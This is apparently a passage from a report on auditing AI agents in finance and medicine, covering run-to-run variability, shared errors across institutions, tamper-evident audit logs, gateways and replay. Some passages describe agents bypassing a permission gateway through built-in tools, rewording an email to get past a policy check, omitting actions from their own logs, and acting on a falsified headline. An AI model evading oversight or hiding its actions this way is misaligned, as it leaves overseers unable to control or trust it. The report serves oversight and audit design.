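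Good records limit the damage from an agent's errors. If the sample turns up a dismissal with no sanctions check on the payee, the bank can search the stored paths for every other dismissal that lacks one and reopen them. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can trace random errors. It doesn't help when the agent gathered all the right facts but misjudged them, because nothing in its path looks unusual.

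### The person wrongly refused

If the agent wrongly refuses the importer's owner a loan, its being right about 97% of applicants is no comfort to the owner. Supporters can reply that a loan officer's good average is no comfort either, and that the owner needs a specific reason and someone who can reverse the decision. Testing provides neither, so this position depends on the records and the appeals process as much as on the statistics.

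Repeated runs can also protect people from chance refusals. The bank could run each application three times, refuse only if all three runs end in refusal, and otherwise send the case to a person. If the agent would wrongly refuse the owner on 10% of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of three wrong refusals would be 0.1%. This creates extra work for staff, because an agent that correctly refuses a bad application on 90% of runs would do so three times in a row only 73% of the time, and staff would have to review the other 27%. The bank would also have to decide which run's reasons to put in the refusal notice if they differed. The extra runs don't help if the agent gets the owner's case wrong every time.

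Disagreement does seem to be a useful warning. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three analysts were unanimous on 83.4% of the items where the three models agreed, but split on 60.2% of the items where the models disagreed. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six models, five times each, about four hospital decisions on which doctors are known to differ, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Some models changed their recommendation on two of the five runs, yet none described the question as uncertain. A doctor who asked only once would have had no sign that the next run might contradict the first.

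### Errors that many institutions share

Human underwriters make different mistakes, so a customer whom one insurer overcharges can try another. If many institutions use the same model, they may all make the same mistake about the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this "outcome homogenization."

A bank can't tell from its own tests whether it makes the same errors as other banks. Suppose every bank wrongly refuses 1% of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to three banks. The chance that all three refuse is one in a million if the banks' errors are independent, and one in a hundred if they are identical. Each bank would measure the same 1% error rate in either case.

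Choosing a different supplier may help less than expected. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In the heart-risk study, ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

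Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). But some of this exclusion may be justified, since firms that judged applicants perfectly for the same job would all reject the same people.

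This problem of what to compare against recurs in the research. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the apparent excess of agreement between models can almost disappear, depending on what the analyst assumes independent models would do. Bommasani found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a model had mixed effects that depended on how each user adapted it. Two banks that give the same model different instructions and data may therefore refuse different applicants.

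Determinism does not prevent shared errors. If every bank ran the same deterministic agent, or followed the same rulebook, an applicant wrongly refused a loan by one bank would be refused by all of them, whereas a little randomness might let one bank approve it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would. The underlying problem is dependence on a few models, and individual banks can't do much about that. A supervisor could give all the banks the same test cases and see whether they fail on the same ones.

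### Unfamiliar cases and changed models

Test results support a claim about future cases only if those cases resemble the test cases. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that models' answers varied less on real patients with undiagnosed rare diseases than on medical exam questions, so a test on exam questions would have overstated the variation for those patients. Fraud cases may also stop resembling the test cases if criminals learn what the agent misses and change their methods.

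A bank can reduce the mismatch by testing the agent on its own past alerts, or by running it alongside staff for a few months without acting on its answers. But the bank then has to treat the staff's decisions as correct. In the melanoma study, an agent that matched the expert panel on every lesion would appear to be wrong on 14.9% of them if a hospital graded it against the original diagnoses. The panel's answers were uncertain too, since on 72 lesions no five experts agreed and the most experienced one decided. Nobody can demonstrate a 1% error rate by comparing an agent with answers this unreliable.

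Model updates also make testing harder. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that ChatGPT gave consistent advice about the study's test patient in repeated checks up to August 2023. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that vendors update models so continuously that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible".

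People's standards also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists re-examined lesions diagnosed 20 years earlier, without knowing the original diagnoses, and classified about a third of those first diagnosed as moles as melanomas. But a vendor can replace an AI model overnight, much faster than the decades over which the pathologists' standards shifted.

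In practice, the bank should treat a changed model as untested. It keeps its graded test cases, runs the new version on them before switching, and compares the results case by case as well as on average. Retesting takes much less effort than the original test because staff have already worked out the right answers. The bank has to know about the change, so if it rents its model, it needs a contract that requires notice or a small set of test cases that it runs every day. It also needs to replace some of the cases regularly. Otherwise staff may keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes those cases, and its score will become a worse measure of how it handles new alerts.

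## How audit trails of agents are recorded, protected and replayed

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what did what, with which data and under which authority. Organizations that let their agents' behavior vary depend on this record to find and correct errors. With little effort, they can make later tampering easy to detect. It is harder to ensure that the software writes a complete and accurate record, and that the record contains enough information for someone to replay the decision.

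### What to record at each step

Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability. An auditor must be able to recover what the agent did, see the context of each action (including retries and approvals), check the action against a stated policy, trace who or what was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. If any one of these fails, the audit's verdict is incomplete or unreliable.

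The table shows these requirements as fields for one step of the furniture importer's alert, the sanctions check on the payee. The values are invented.

| Field | Sample value | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Case, run and step | Alert 48213, run 1, step 2, following step 1 | Puts steps in order and keeps repeated runs apart |
| Time | June 4, 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Shows which facts were available |
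| Model and prompt | Model version of May 12, prompt version 31 | Shows whether the bank was running the version it tested |
| Settings actually sent | Temperature 0, no seed | Helps explain a different result in a replay |
| Tool and inputs | Sanctions check on "Larch Trading Ltd" | Shows that the agent screened the payee and not the importer |
| Result | No match, list version of June 4 | Shows the evidence the agent had |
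| Retries and errors | First attempt timed out, second succeeded | Separates "no match" from "no answer" |
| Rule version | Payments policy 7, which requires a payee check | Shows which rule applied that day |
| Permissions | May read the sanctions list, may not release payments over $25,000 | Shows what the agent could have done |
| Authority | Alert agent 3, for the financial crime team | Identifies who answers for the step |
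| Approval | None required | Shows whether a person had to agree |
| Final effect | None, because a lookup changes nothing | Connects the record to events outside the agent |

The last entry of the run would include the name of the investigator who released the importer's payment, under approval, and the payment system's reference number, under effect.

An audit record that copies the model's settings from a configuration file can be wrong. For example, the file may set the temperature to zero when the model doesn't accept that setting, and the software may silently leave it out.

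Audit records can easily omit the inputs to an agent's tools. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines AIMS, a draft internet standard for agents' identities and permissions. The standard's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

Failed and forbidden steps belong in the record too. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of successful steps would show only an approved email, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had got around the policy. *Agentao* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tools, therefore logs an entry for the permission decision on every attempted call, even when permission is denied. If the call runs, it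 logs two more entries, one for the start and one for the end.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping runs that ended in timeouts or garbled output, which people often delete before they analyze results. Without these runs, a reviewer can't distinguish a failure of the agent from a failure of the equipment around it. It also warns against coarse log entries, because if one entry covers a plan, three tool calls and an edit, nobody can tell which of them went wrong.

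In IT Finanzmagazin's *Ihr Audit-Log rettet Sie nicht* (2026), Christoph Bieselt of the firm Dayy argues that even a full log shows only what happened, while an examiner may also ask which actions the agent could have taken and what prevented it from taking others. Recording the permissions in force at each step partly answers these questions. But a recorded permission doesn't prove that any software enforced it, so the bank also needs evidence that the limits work.

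### Links and common formats

Tracing an error that spreads from one decision to another requires a record of how the steps are linked, not just a list of them. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trading agent. On day 1 it reads a falsified headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores the belief that the chipmaker's outlook is positive. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. If the record links the belief to the headline and each purchase to the belief, the reviewer can trace the loss back to the headline and then forward to both purchases. An unrelated bond trade on day 4 has no such link, so the reviewer can leave it alone.

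The same links would let the bank find every alert that relied on a faulty version of its sanctions list, and reopen only those.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, offers a common format for the basic entries. It represents each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it, and has conventions for agents and tool calls. A bank that uses the format can examine agents from several vendors with the same software. However, the conventions are still in development, and Ren and colleagues note that they lack fields finance needs, such as the date for which a piece of data was correct and the intention behind an order.

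Formal standards for AI logging are also unfinished. According to Zhao, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by September 2026, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

### Recording outside the agent's control

If the agent, or the software that runs it, writes the only log, that log may omit an action or contain an approval that nobody gave. Putting a gateway between the agent and its tools is safer. The gateway receives each request, checks whether the agent has permission, writes a log entry, runs the tool and records the result. The agent has no password for the gateway's log.

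Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of the software that ran an agent. The software's own tamper-evident log revealed none of them, while a log kept elsewhere revealed all 28.

The gateway can monitor only what passes through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway with two programs for running agents and left their built-in tools for files, commands and web access switched on. The model used these tools to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. A bank that installs a gateway therefore has to close every other route, for example by giving only the gateway the passwords to the payment system.

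Checking and recording each action before it runs adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway their group built, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 consecutive tool calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Aegis adds signed entries to a tamper-evident log. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay from ten such checks on an alert.

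False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but it also stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If it stopped a bank's harmless calls at that rate, each independently of the others, about 11% of alerts with ten such calls would have at least one stopped by mistake (1 − 0.988^10).

Aegis records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited a working system.

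### Making later changes visible

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. It works against ordinary users, but an administrator who controls the machine may be able to get around it.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable because each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. With SHA-256, the usual method, it has 64 characters. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one.

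Suppose that on another run the agent screened the importer and forgot the payee. With invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters, the log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched the importer's profile | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Screened the importer: no match | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Proposed "dismiss" | b904 | 25fa |

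Months later, an employee hides the missed check by changing "importer" to "payee" in entry 2. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now e13d, but entry 3 still contains b904. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will see that the link between the two entries is broken.

An employee who can edit the whole log can repair the link by putting e13d into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's fingerprint as, say, 6d70. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who has kept the original 25fa can tell it has changed. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a valid chain of two entries.

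The bank should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if the organization under audit runs an append-only log, the auditor still has to trust that organization. If the bank sends a fingerprint only once an hour, an insider has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries undetected.

An outside service can timestamp the fingerprints. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the service adds the time and signs the result, which proves that the data existed by then. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The bank can also sign its own entries so that an examiner can verify them without using the bank's systems. Nian and colleagues give signed records the highest of their four integrity levels, above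 hash-chained, append-only and unprotected records. But a signature shows only which key was used, so an agent with access to the key can sign a false entry.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that reduces the number of fingerprints a bank must send. It builds a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints of many entries in pairs and repeating this with the results until only one is left. To prove that the importer's entry belongs to a batch of a million, the bank needs to show only about 20 other fingerprints (2^20 is roughly a million) and none of the other customers' entries. The system puts the final fingerprint on a blockchain, but a timestamping service or a public log could serve the same purpose.

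### What a hash cannot show

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since an outsider last received a fingerprint. It doesn't show that the entries are true or that the log contains every action. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals.

If the sanctions service fails and badly written software records the failure as "no match", the chain and the signature will protect that false entry as well as they would a true one. They also protect the agent's stated reasoning, whether or not it reflects what caused the decision.

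Zhao proves the limit on completeness by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, the agent took three actions, all with approval. In the other, it also took a fourth without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both and every signature is valid, so an auditor who reads only that log can never conclude that all the agent's actions had approval. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the missing action changes nothing in the log.

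A second record can reveal an action missing from the agent's log if it comes from a system that the action had to pass through. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent may email an attachment outside the firm only after a person gives an approval that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent's log passes every check and lists three such emails, but the mail server delivered four. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account.

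The importer's bank could do the same with its payment system. Auditors would then compare the two lists. A payment that appears only in the payment system suggests the agent's log is incomplete, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

Disproving a claim about an agent is easier than confirming it. A single email with no logged approval disproves the claim that a person approved every email, if the approval log is complete. To confirm the claim, an auditor has to match every email in the mail server's records with an approval. If the firm has lost an hour of the approval log, Zhao's rule is to report the emails from that hour as undecidable, not as policy violations. The lost log is a separate finding against the firm.

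The source of an approval matters too. One email in Zhao's example has a user's confirmation from the chat window in the agent's log, but no matching approval on the separate server that issues permissions. The email violates the firm's policy. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own software recorded a click under that user's name.

### Replaying a decision

Software replays a decision by intercepting the agent's calls and returning the recorded answers. What an auditor can learn depends on which parts run again.

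| What runs again | What comes from the record | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | What happened |
| The software around the model | The model's answers and the tool results | Whether the same answers lead to the same actions |
| The model | The tool results | Whether the model would decide the same way on the same facts |
| A repaired component | The steps before it | Whether the repair would have prevented the error |

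Replay that uses stored answers should always reproduce the original decision, so a match is not evidence that the model would give the same answers if called again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) demonstrates this kind of replay with a program that researches companies for investors. Using stored answers to 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, the program writes an identical log of 671 events each time. The surrounding code must also take the time of day and any random numbers from the record, or it may behave differently during replay.

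*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, doesn't guarantee an exact replay of a vendor-hosted model, because the vendor may have changed it. Its "exact" mode only reports whether the record contains what an exact replay would need, such as a seed for every call, without running anything.

Even with the right model, the agent may make a request during replay that it didn't make the first time. Suppose it asks who owns the payee, which nobody looked up in June. The replay software could respond in several ways:

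- It could stop and report the first difference. This is the safest choice for an audit because it introduces no new facts, but the replay ends without a decision.
- It could look in a saved copy of the database from June 4. This gives the agent the facts of that day, if the bank kept a copy.
- It could query the live database and mark the answer as new. The replay can then continue, but if the payee changed hands in August, a different decision may reflect the new owner.

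The software shouldn't return an empty result, which the agent could mistake for an answer.

Nakajima's system offers two of these behaviors. In strict mode, it stops at the first event that differs from the record. In permissive mode, it makes a new call to the model whenever a request has no recorded answer.

Replay results should include the replays that stop early. Suppose the bank replays the importer's alert 20 times with the model running. The model reaches the original decision 14 times and a different one twice, and four replays stop at a request with no recorded answer. Leaving those four out would give an agreement rate of 88%, but if all 20 had finished, the rate could have been anywhere from 70% to 90%.

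The software also needs a rule for matching requests to recorded ones. Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches them by position, so the second call to a tool gets the second recorded answer. It raises an error if the number of calls changes, but it doesn't detect when two calls to the same tool swap places. With this rule alone, a replayed agent that screened the payee first could receive the importer's result. Nakajima's system instead matches on a fingerprint of the whole request. This prevents the mix-up, but a request about "Larch Trading Limited" would not match one about "Larch Trading Ltd" unless the software standardized names first.

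Replay must not repeat the original effects, such as releasing the importer's payment again. In Chronicle, developers mark each call that the software should record and replay, and any call they forget to mark runs live. Chawla and Koul advise using an isolated test environment when a tool that can do damage has to run.

After an incident, replaying the record with a repaired component can show whether the repair works. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, someone wanted to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the tool treated the figure as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. Their test takes the model's request from the record, runs the trading tool with a new limit, and confirms that the tool now blocks the order. In all six incidents, such a test rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code. A test that took every step from the record couldn't distinguish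 the two versions, because it never ran the tool.

These results show that the method works but not how many real faults it would catch. Chawla and Koul simulated the language model and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. Each test also covers only the input in its recording, so a limit that works for this trade may fail for another.

### Whether auditors can find the evidence

A bank can record everything an auditor needs and still leave the auditor unable to find it. Mao and colleagues tested this with QuantHarness, their trading-strategy system, using 44 records of strategies that had been tested and approved. In 28 of the records, they had changed the strategy's code after approval, and the system had wrongly accepted half of the changed versions.

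A language model, GPT-5.5, acted as the auditor. For each record, it had to find 12 or 13 pieces of evidence, such as the test report and the approved code, and give the exact location and fingerprint of each. The researchers then tried to replay the decision from what it found.

| Records available | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organized by stage, with links | 100% | 44 of 44 |
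| The same files, unorganized | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

With the unorganized files, the auditor found 43.2% of the evidence. That was enough to determine in six cases whether the approval covered the final code, but the auditor could not rerun the tests in any case because it never found all the inputs. A single missing configuration file is enough to stop a replay.

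The comparison exaggerates the benefit of organizing the files. The auditor could make only 12 searches or other lookups per record, and the organized version came with an extra tool that found several items in one lookup. An auditor with the unorganized files had little chance of finding everything within that limit, and a person with a few days would probably do better. The result for the final files is more robust because more searching cannot recover evidence that was never kept.

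In these replays, the software reran the checks and the simulated trading, and determined again whether the approval applied to the final version. It reused the recorded recommendation of the model that had reviewed the strategy instead of running that model again. The 44 successful replays therefore do not show whether the model would repeat its judgment.

Research systems rarely keep records this good. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in studies of trading agents: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose or authorization, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The best study recorded three of the five. Reasoning text, the weakest evidence, was among the items recorded most often, and human approvals were among the rarest. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so the details are provisional. The survey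 covers only published research, and trading firms may keep better records internally.

Because agents make more decisions than people can read, Ren and colleagues propose an AI assistant for auditors. Ordinary software would keep the records, replay decisions and compare the agent's account of its holdings with the broker's. The assistant, a language model, would read this evidence, work out timelines and draft findings. They set four conditions:

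1. Every finding must cite the records behind it and state how strong each one is.
2. The assistant must be unable to change the records or the trading agent, and must use a different family of model from the agent, since related models may share blind spots.
3. A person must check the cited records, and not only the assistant's summary, before signing.
4. Each finding must show how far anyone has verified it, from a bare assertion to confirmation by an independent assessor.

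Nobody has yet tested the whole arrangement. Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults in a simulation and measuring whether the assistant finds affected decisions that the ordinary software misses. Finding the origin of a fault may be the hardest part. In a 2025 benchmark they cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures but the decisive step in only 14.2%, though newer models may do better.

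### Privacy, deletion and storage

A record complete enough for replay contains the importer's financial history and perhaps the names of its staff. In a hospital, it would contain the patient's chart. The record therefore duplicates the organization's most sensitive data, and auditors, engineers and vendors may all want access to it. Privacy law generally requires organizations to keep no more personal data than they need. Under the GDPR, people can also ask an organization to delete their data, unless another law requires the organization to keep it.

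Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so Kodathala encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry. When someone has a right to deletion, the software clears the encrypted contents but leaves the entry in place. The chain can stay valid if each link depends on a fingerprint of the contents rather than the contents themselves. An auditor can then confirm that the entry existed but can't see whose name the agent screened or replay the decision.

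The fingerprint that remains after the data is deleted can itself reveal personal data. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so a computer can quickly calculate the fingerprints of all billion possibilities and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and destroy that number when it deletes the data. Organizations may be unable to delete anything from a blockchain, so they should put only well-protected fingerprints on it.

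Another approach is to remove sensitive details before storing the record, as Chawla and Koul's software does with passwords and personal data. This protects people better than deleting the details later, but it can make a replay useless. For example, an agent can't repeat a sanctions check on a payee whose name is missing. Replacing each name with a consistent code would let an auditor follow the payee through the record, but not test whether the agent matched the name correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the record should distinguish details withheld for privacy from details the system never captured, since an auditor would otherwise see the same blank for both.

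Organizations can also limit who sees what. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry by default and lets the operator disclose entries one at a time, so an examiner could read the importer's alert without seeing other customers' data. Zhao recommends that the second record, such as the payment system's list, contain only the fields an auditor needs for the comparison. These measures don't show how much an organization can remove before an audit fails, and Nian and colleagues say their work leaves that question open.

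Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. Chronicle's records took up at most 1.44 kilobytes per step in small tests. At that size, a bank that handles 50,000 alerts a month, with ten steps each, would need about 720 megabytes a month. If the bank stored everything the model reads at each step, and that came to 80 kilobytes, it would accumulate 40 gigabytes a month, or 2.4 terabytes in five years, which is still affordable. It could reduce this by storing repeated text, such as the agent's instructions, only once. Medical images would take far more space.

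Engineers often save money by keeping only a sample of their logs. A sample is enough for measuring a system's speed, but a bank that kept a random 10% would have a 90% chance of having no record of the importer's alert. The bank would do better to keep the compact fields for as long as the law requires and delete the full text after perhaps a year, which would also save space and reduce the privacy risk. Once the text was deleted, the bank could still show that the agent had screened the payee but could not replay the decision.

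## How much agents vary between runs, and whether repeatable agents are more accurate

In experiments on invented financial cases, agents usually repeat their decisions but often take different steps to reach them. An agent tends to be right more often on cases where its runs agree. But the most repeatable agent in a comparison is often not the most accurate, and is sometimes the least accurate.

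### Repeated runs on financial tasks

The revised version of Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*, which first appeared in January 2026, analyzes 2,957 runs on two tasks, each with 50 invented cases and simulated tools. In the compliance task, the cases are transaction alerts like the furniture importer's. In the data-repair task, the agent examines an error in financial data and chooses whether to fix it automatically, escalate it to a person or quarantine it. Models on local machines handled each case eight times, and hosted models handled each case three times.

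The study's measure is unanimity, which is strict because a single different run counts as a failure for the whole case:

U(case) = 1 if all k runs match, and 0 otherwise

U = the average of U(case) over all cases

A score of 84% therefore means that all runs agreed on 84% of the cases. Khatchadourian calculates unanimity separately for the decision, the set of tools the agent used, and the sequence of tool calls, including repeated calls.

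| Model | Runs per case | Compliance: decision | Compliance: tool sequence | Data repair: decision | Data repair: tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | Not included | Not included |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
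| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 shows the largest gap between repeating its decision and repeating its tool sequence. On data repair, it repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its tool sequence on only 26%. On 44% of those cases, at least one run used a tool that another run didn't. Its variation on compliance was milder, because it used the same set of tools on every run of every case and changed only their order or the number of calls. On three compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its tool sequence but changed its decision.

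In case DQ-001, Claude Sonnet 4 handled a trade that had a negative price. All three runs ended in "quarantine". On the first run, the agent fetched the error details, searched past fixes twice, checked the reference data and called the tool that alerts a person. On the other two, it checked the reference data earlier, searched past fixes three times and alerted nobody.

The "quarantine" decisions may be defaults that the software recorded when it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer. The default was "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data repair. The logs don't mark the defaults, so some of the agreement in the table could come from repeated failures to answer in the right format.

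The study has other weaknesses, most of which Khatchadourian acknowledges. The models are old, and two were tested on only some of the cases (44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 25 for Claude Opus 4 on data repair). The logs list a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests never set one, so these models ran at their default. When decisions changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and lost the tools' results, which an investigator would need to explain the change. The revision drops a third task with inconsistent totals and labels, and a pooled correlation from earlier versions. It does not measure whether the more repeatable models were more often right.

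### Why the number of runs matters

The rows of the table are hard to compare because their run counts differ. If an agent returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k independent runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which falls from 73% for three runs to about 43% for eight. Qwen's perfect score over eight runs is stronger evidence of repeatability than a perfect score over three would be, and the Claude models would probably have scored lower with eight.

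Comparing runs in pairs avoids this problem. The chance that two runs of this agent match is 0.9^2 + 0.1^2, or 82%, however many runs the tester makes. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting pairwise disagreement so that studies with different numbers of runs can be compared.

Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench*, uses a more lenient measure, the share of runs that match the most common result for the case. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 compliance and data-repair cases three times. The table shows the results for the cases with complete records.

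| What must match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the apparent improvement from Claude Sonnet 4's 82% and 84% to Claude Sonnet 5's 94.2% could come from the change of measure. When three runs split two to one, the case scores 67% on the measure used for Sonnet 5 and zero on the unanimity measure used for Sonnet 4. An average of 94.2% could therefore mean that the runs were unanimous on as few as 83% of cases.

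Many differences in paths are harmless. The strictest comparison counts any change in free text, such as an agent's reason for escalating a case. Among older runs, Khatchadourian found 122 sets of repeated runs in which every decision agreed but the tool names varied. In 17 of these, only the order changed, and in 58 the agent called the same tools a different number of times. The other 47 involved different tools. In 36 of those, the difference included a tool for control or action, not just tools for gathering evidence, so a compliance officer would probably want to look at them.

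Average scores can hide cases in which an agent repeats its decision but not its path. Qwen 2.5 7B had the same average agreement, 99.625%, for decisions and for tool sequences. On one data error, it decided on an automatic fix in all eight runs but called the tool that applies the fix in only seven. In another case, one decision differed and all the paths matched, so the two averages came out equal.

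Agents vary much less when the task leaves them little choice. In a separate test, two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, had to call the same four tools to reconcile each pair of financial records. They repeated the decision, the final text and the full path on all eight runs of every case with usable records.

### Model size and output drift

*LLM Output Drift*, an earlier study by Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), seemed to show that only small models are repeatable enough for banks. They gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and writing database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. At temperature zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, produced identical text every time. GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time.

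Khatchadourian and Franco's evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that large models are unsuitable for regulated work. They tested only one large model, through one hosting service. Thinking Machines Lab had already obtained identical answers from a model almost twice as large, so size alone doesn't prevent repeatability.

Repeatability also depended on the task. At a temperature of 0.2, four of the five models still wrote identical database queries on every run, but their answers about company filings were identical only 25% to 88% of the time. The study measured only whether the text repeated, not whether it was correct.

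### Repeated runs in medicine

Changes between runs matter more when an agent orders treatment. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small open models on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read patients' records and order tests, drugs and referrals. Each model did each task five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs.

At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, it changed the content of the order, such as the test, the drug or the dose. Two runs of the same task had different orders 78% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, this fell to 33% across the 21 tasks where it placed any orders.

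Much of this variation didn't show up in the benchmark's scores. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed every run, so the score stayed the same while the orders changed. Some orders differed only in the web address the agent sent them to. When the researchers sent an identical order to two such addresses, the record server created it at one and rejected it at the other. But during the test, the benchmark sent the agent a success message for both addresses. A hospital audit trail that relied on such messages would include orders that were never created.

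These rates are weak evidence about leading models, because the researchers used small models that they had compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. No model passed every run of a task while changing what it ordered. The researchers saw agents fail in different ways, but their results don't establish whether a stronger agent would also succeed in different ways.

A much stronger model can still change its answers between runs even when its average score barely changes. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on questions about patients' records, such as predicting the diagnoses from a hospital stay. The standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points out of 100, but all five runs gave the same set of answers to only 30% to 75% of the questions, depending on the questions and the setup.

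Models with similar average scores can also differ greatly in consistency. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* tested several models three times on each of 54 clinical cases and scored each response out of 15. GPT-5.1's average was unremarkable, but its scores on the same case typically varied about twice as much as those of the next most variable model. On one case, its scores differed by 11 points.

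### Succeeding on every attempt

An organization that cares about both accuracy and repeatability can measure pass^k (read "pass to the power k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then:

chance that all k succeed (pass^k) = p^k

chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that all k have the same outcome = p^k + (1 − p)^k

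The last formula measures agreement, so an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts gets the same outcome three times in a row 73% of the time, and so does one that succeeds on 10%. But pass^3, the chance that all three attempts succeed, is 73% for the first agent and 0.1% for the second.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports these measures for 12 models on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 46.3% of attempts. It succeeded on all three attempts for 28% of tasks, and its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts was 57.4%.

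GPT-5.5's successes were concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 10% of them (0.463^3). A hospital might therefore find some kinds of work that the agent does reliably, even though its average success rate is low.

The weakest model, Grok-4.20, repeated its outcomes more often than GPT-5.5 did. Each model attempted 100 tasks three times. Grok-4.20 succeeded on only 16 of its 300 attempts. Three of those successes were on one task and the other 13 were on at most 13 others, so it failed all three attempts on at least 86 tasks. Its outcome was therefore the same every time on at least 87 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 139 times, including 84 successes on the 28 tasks it always solved. The other 55 came from tasks it solved at most twice, so at least 28 tasks had mixed outcomes and at most 72 had the same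 outcome every time.

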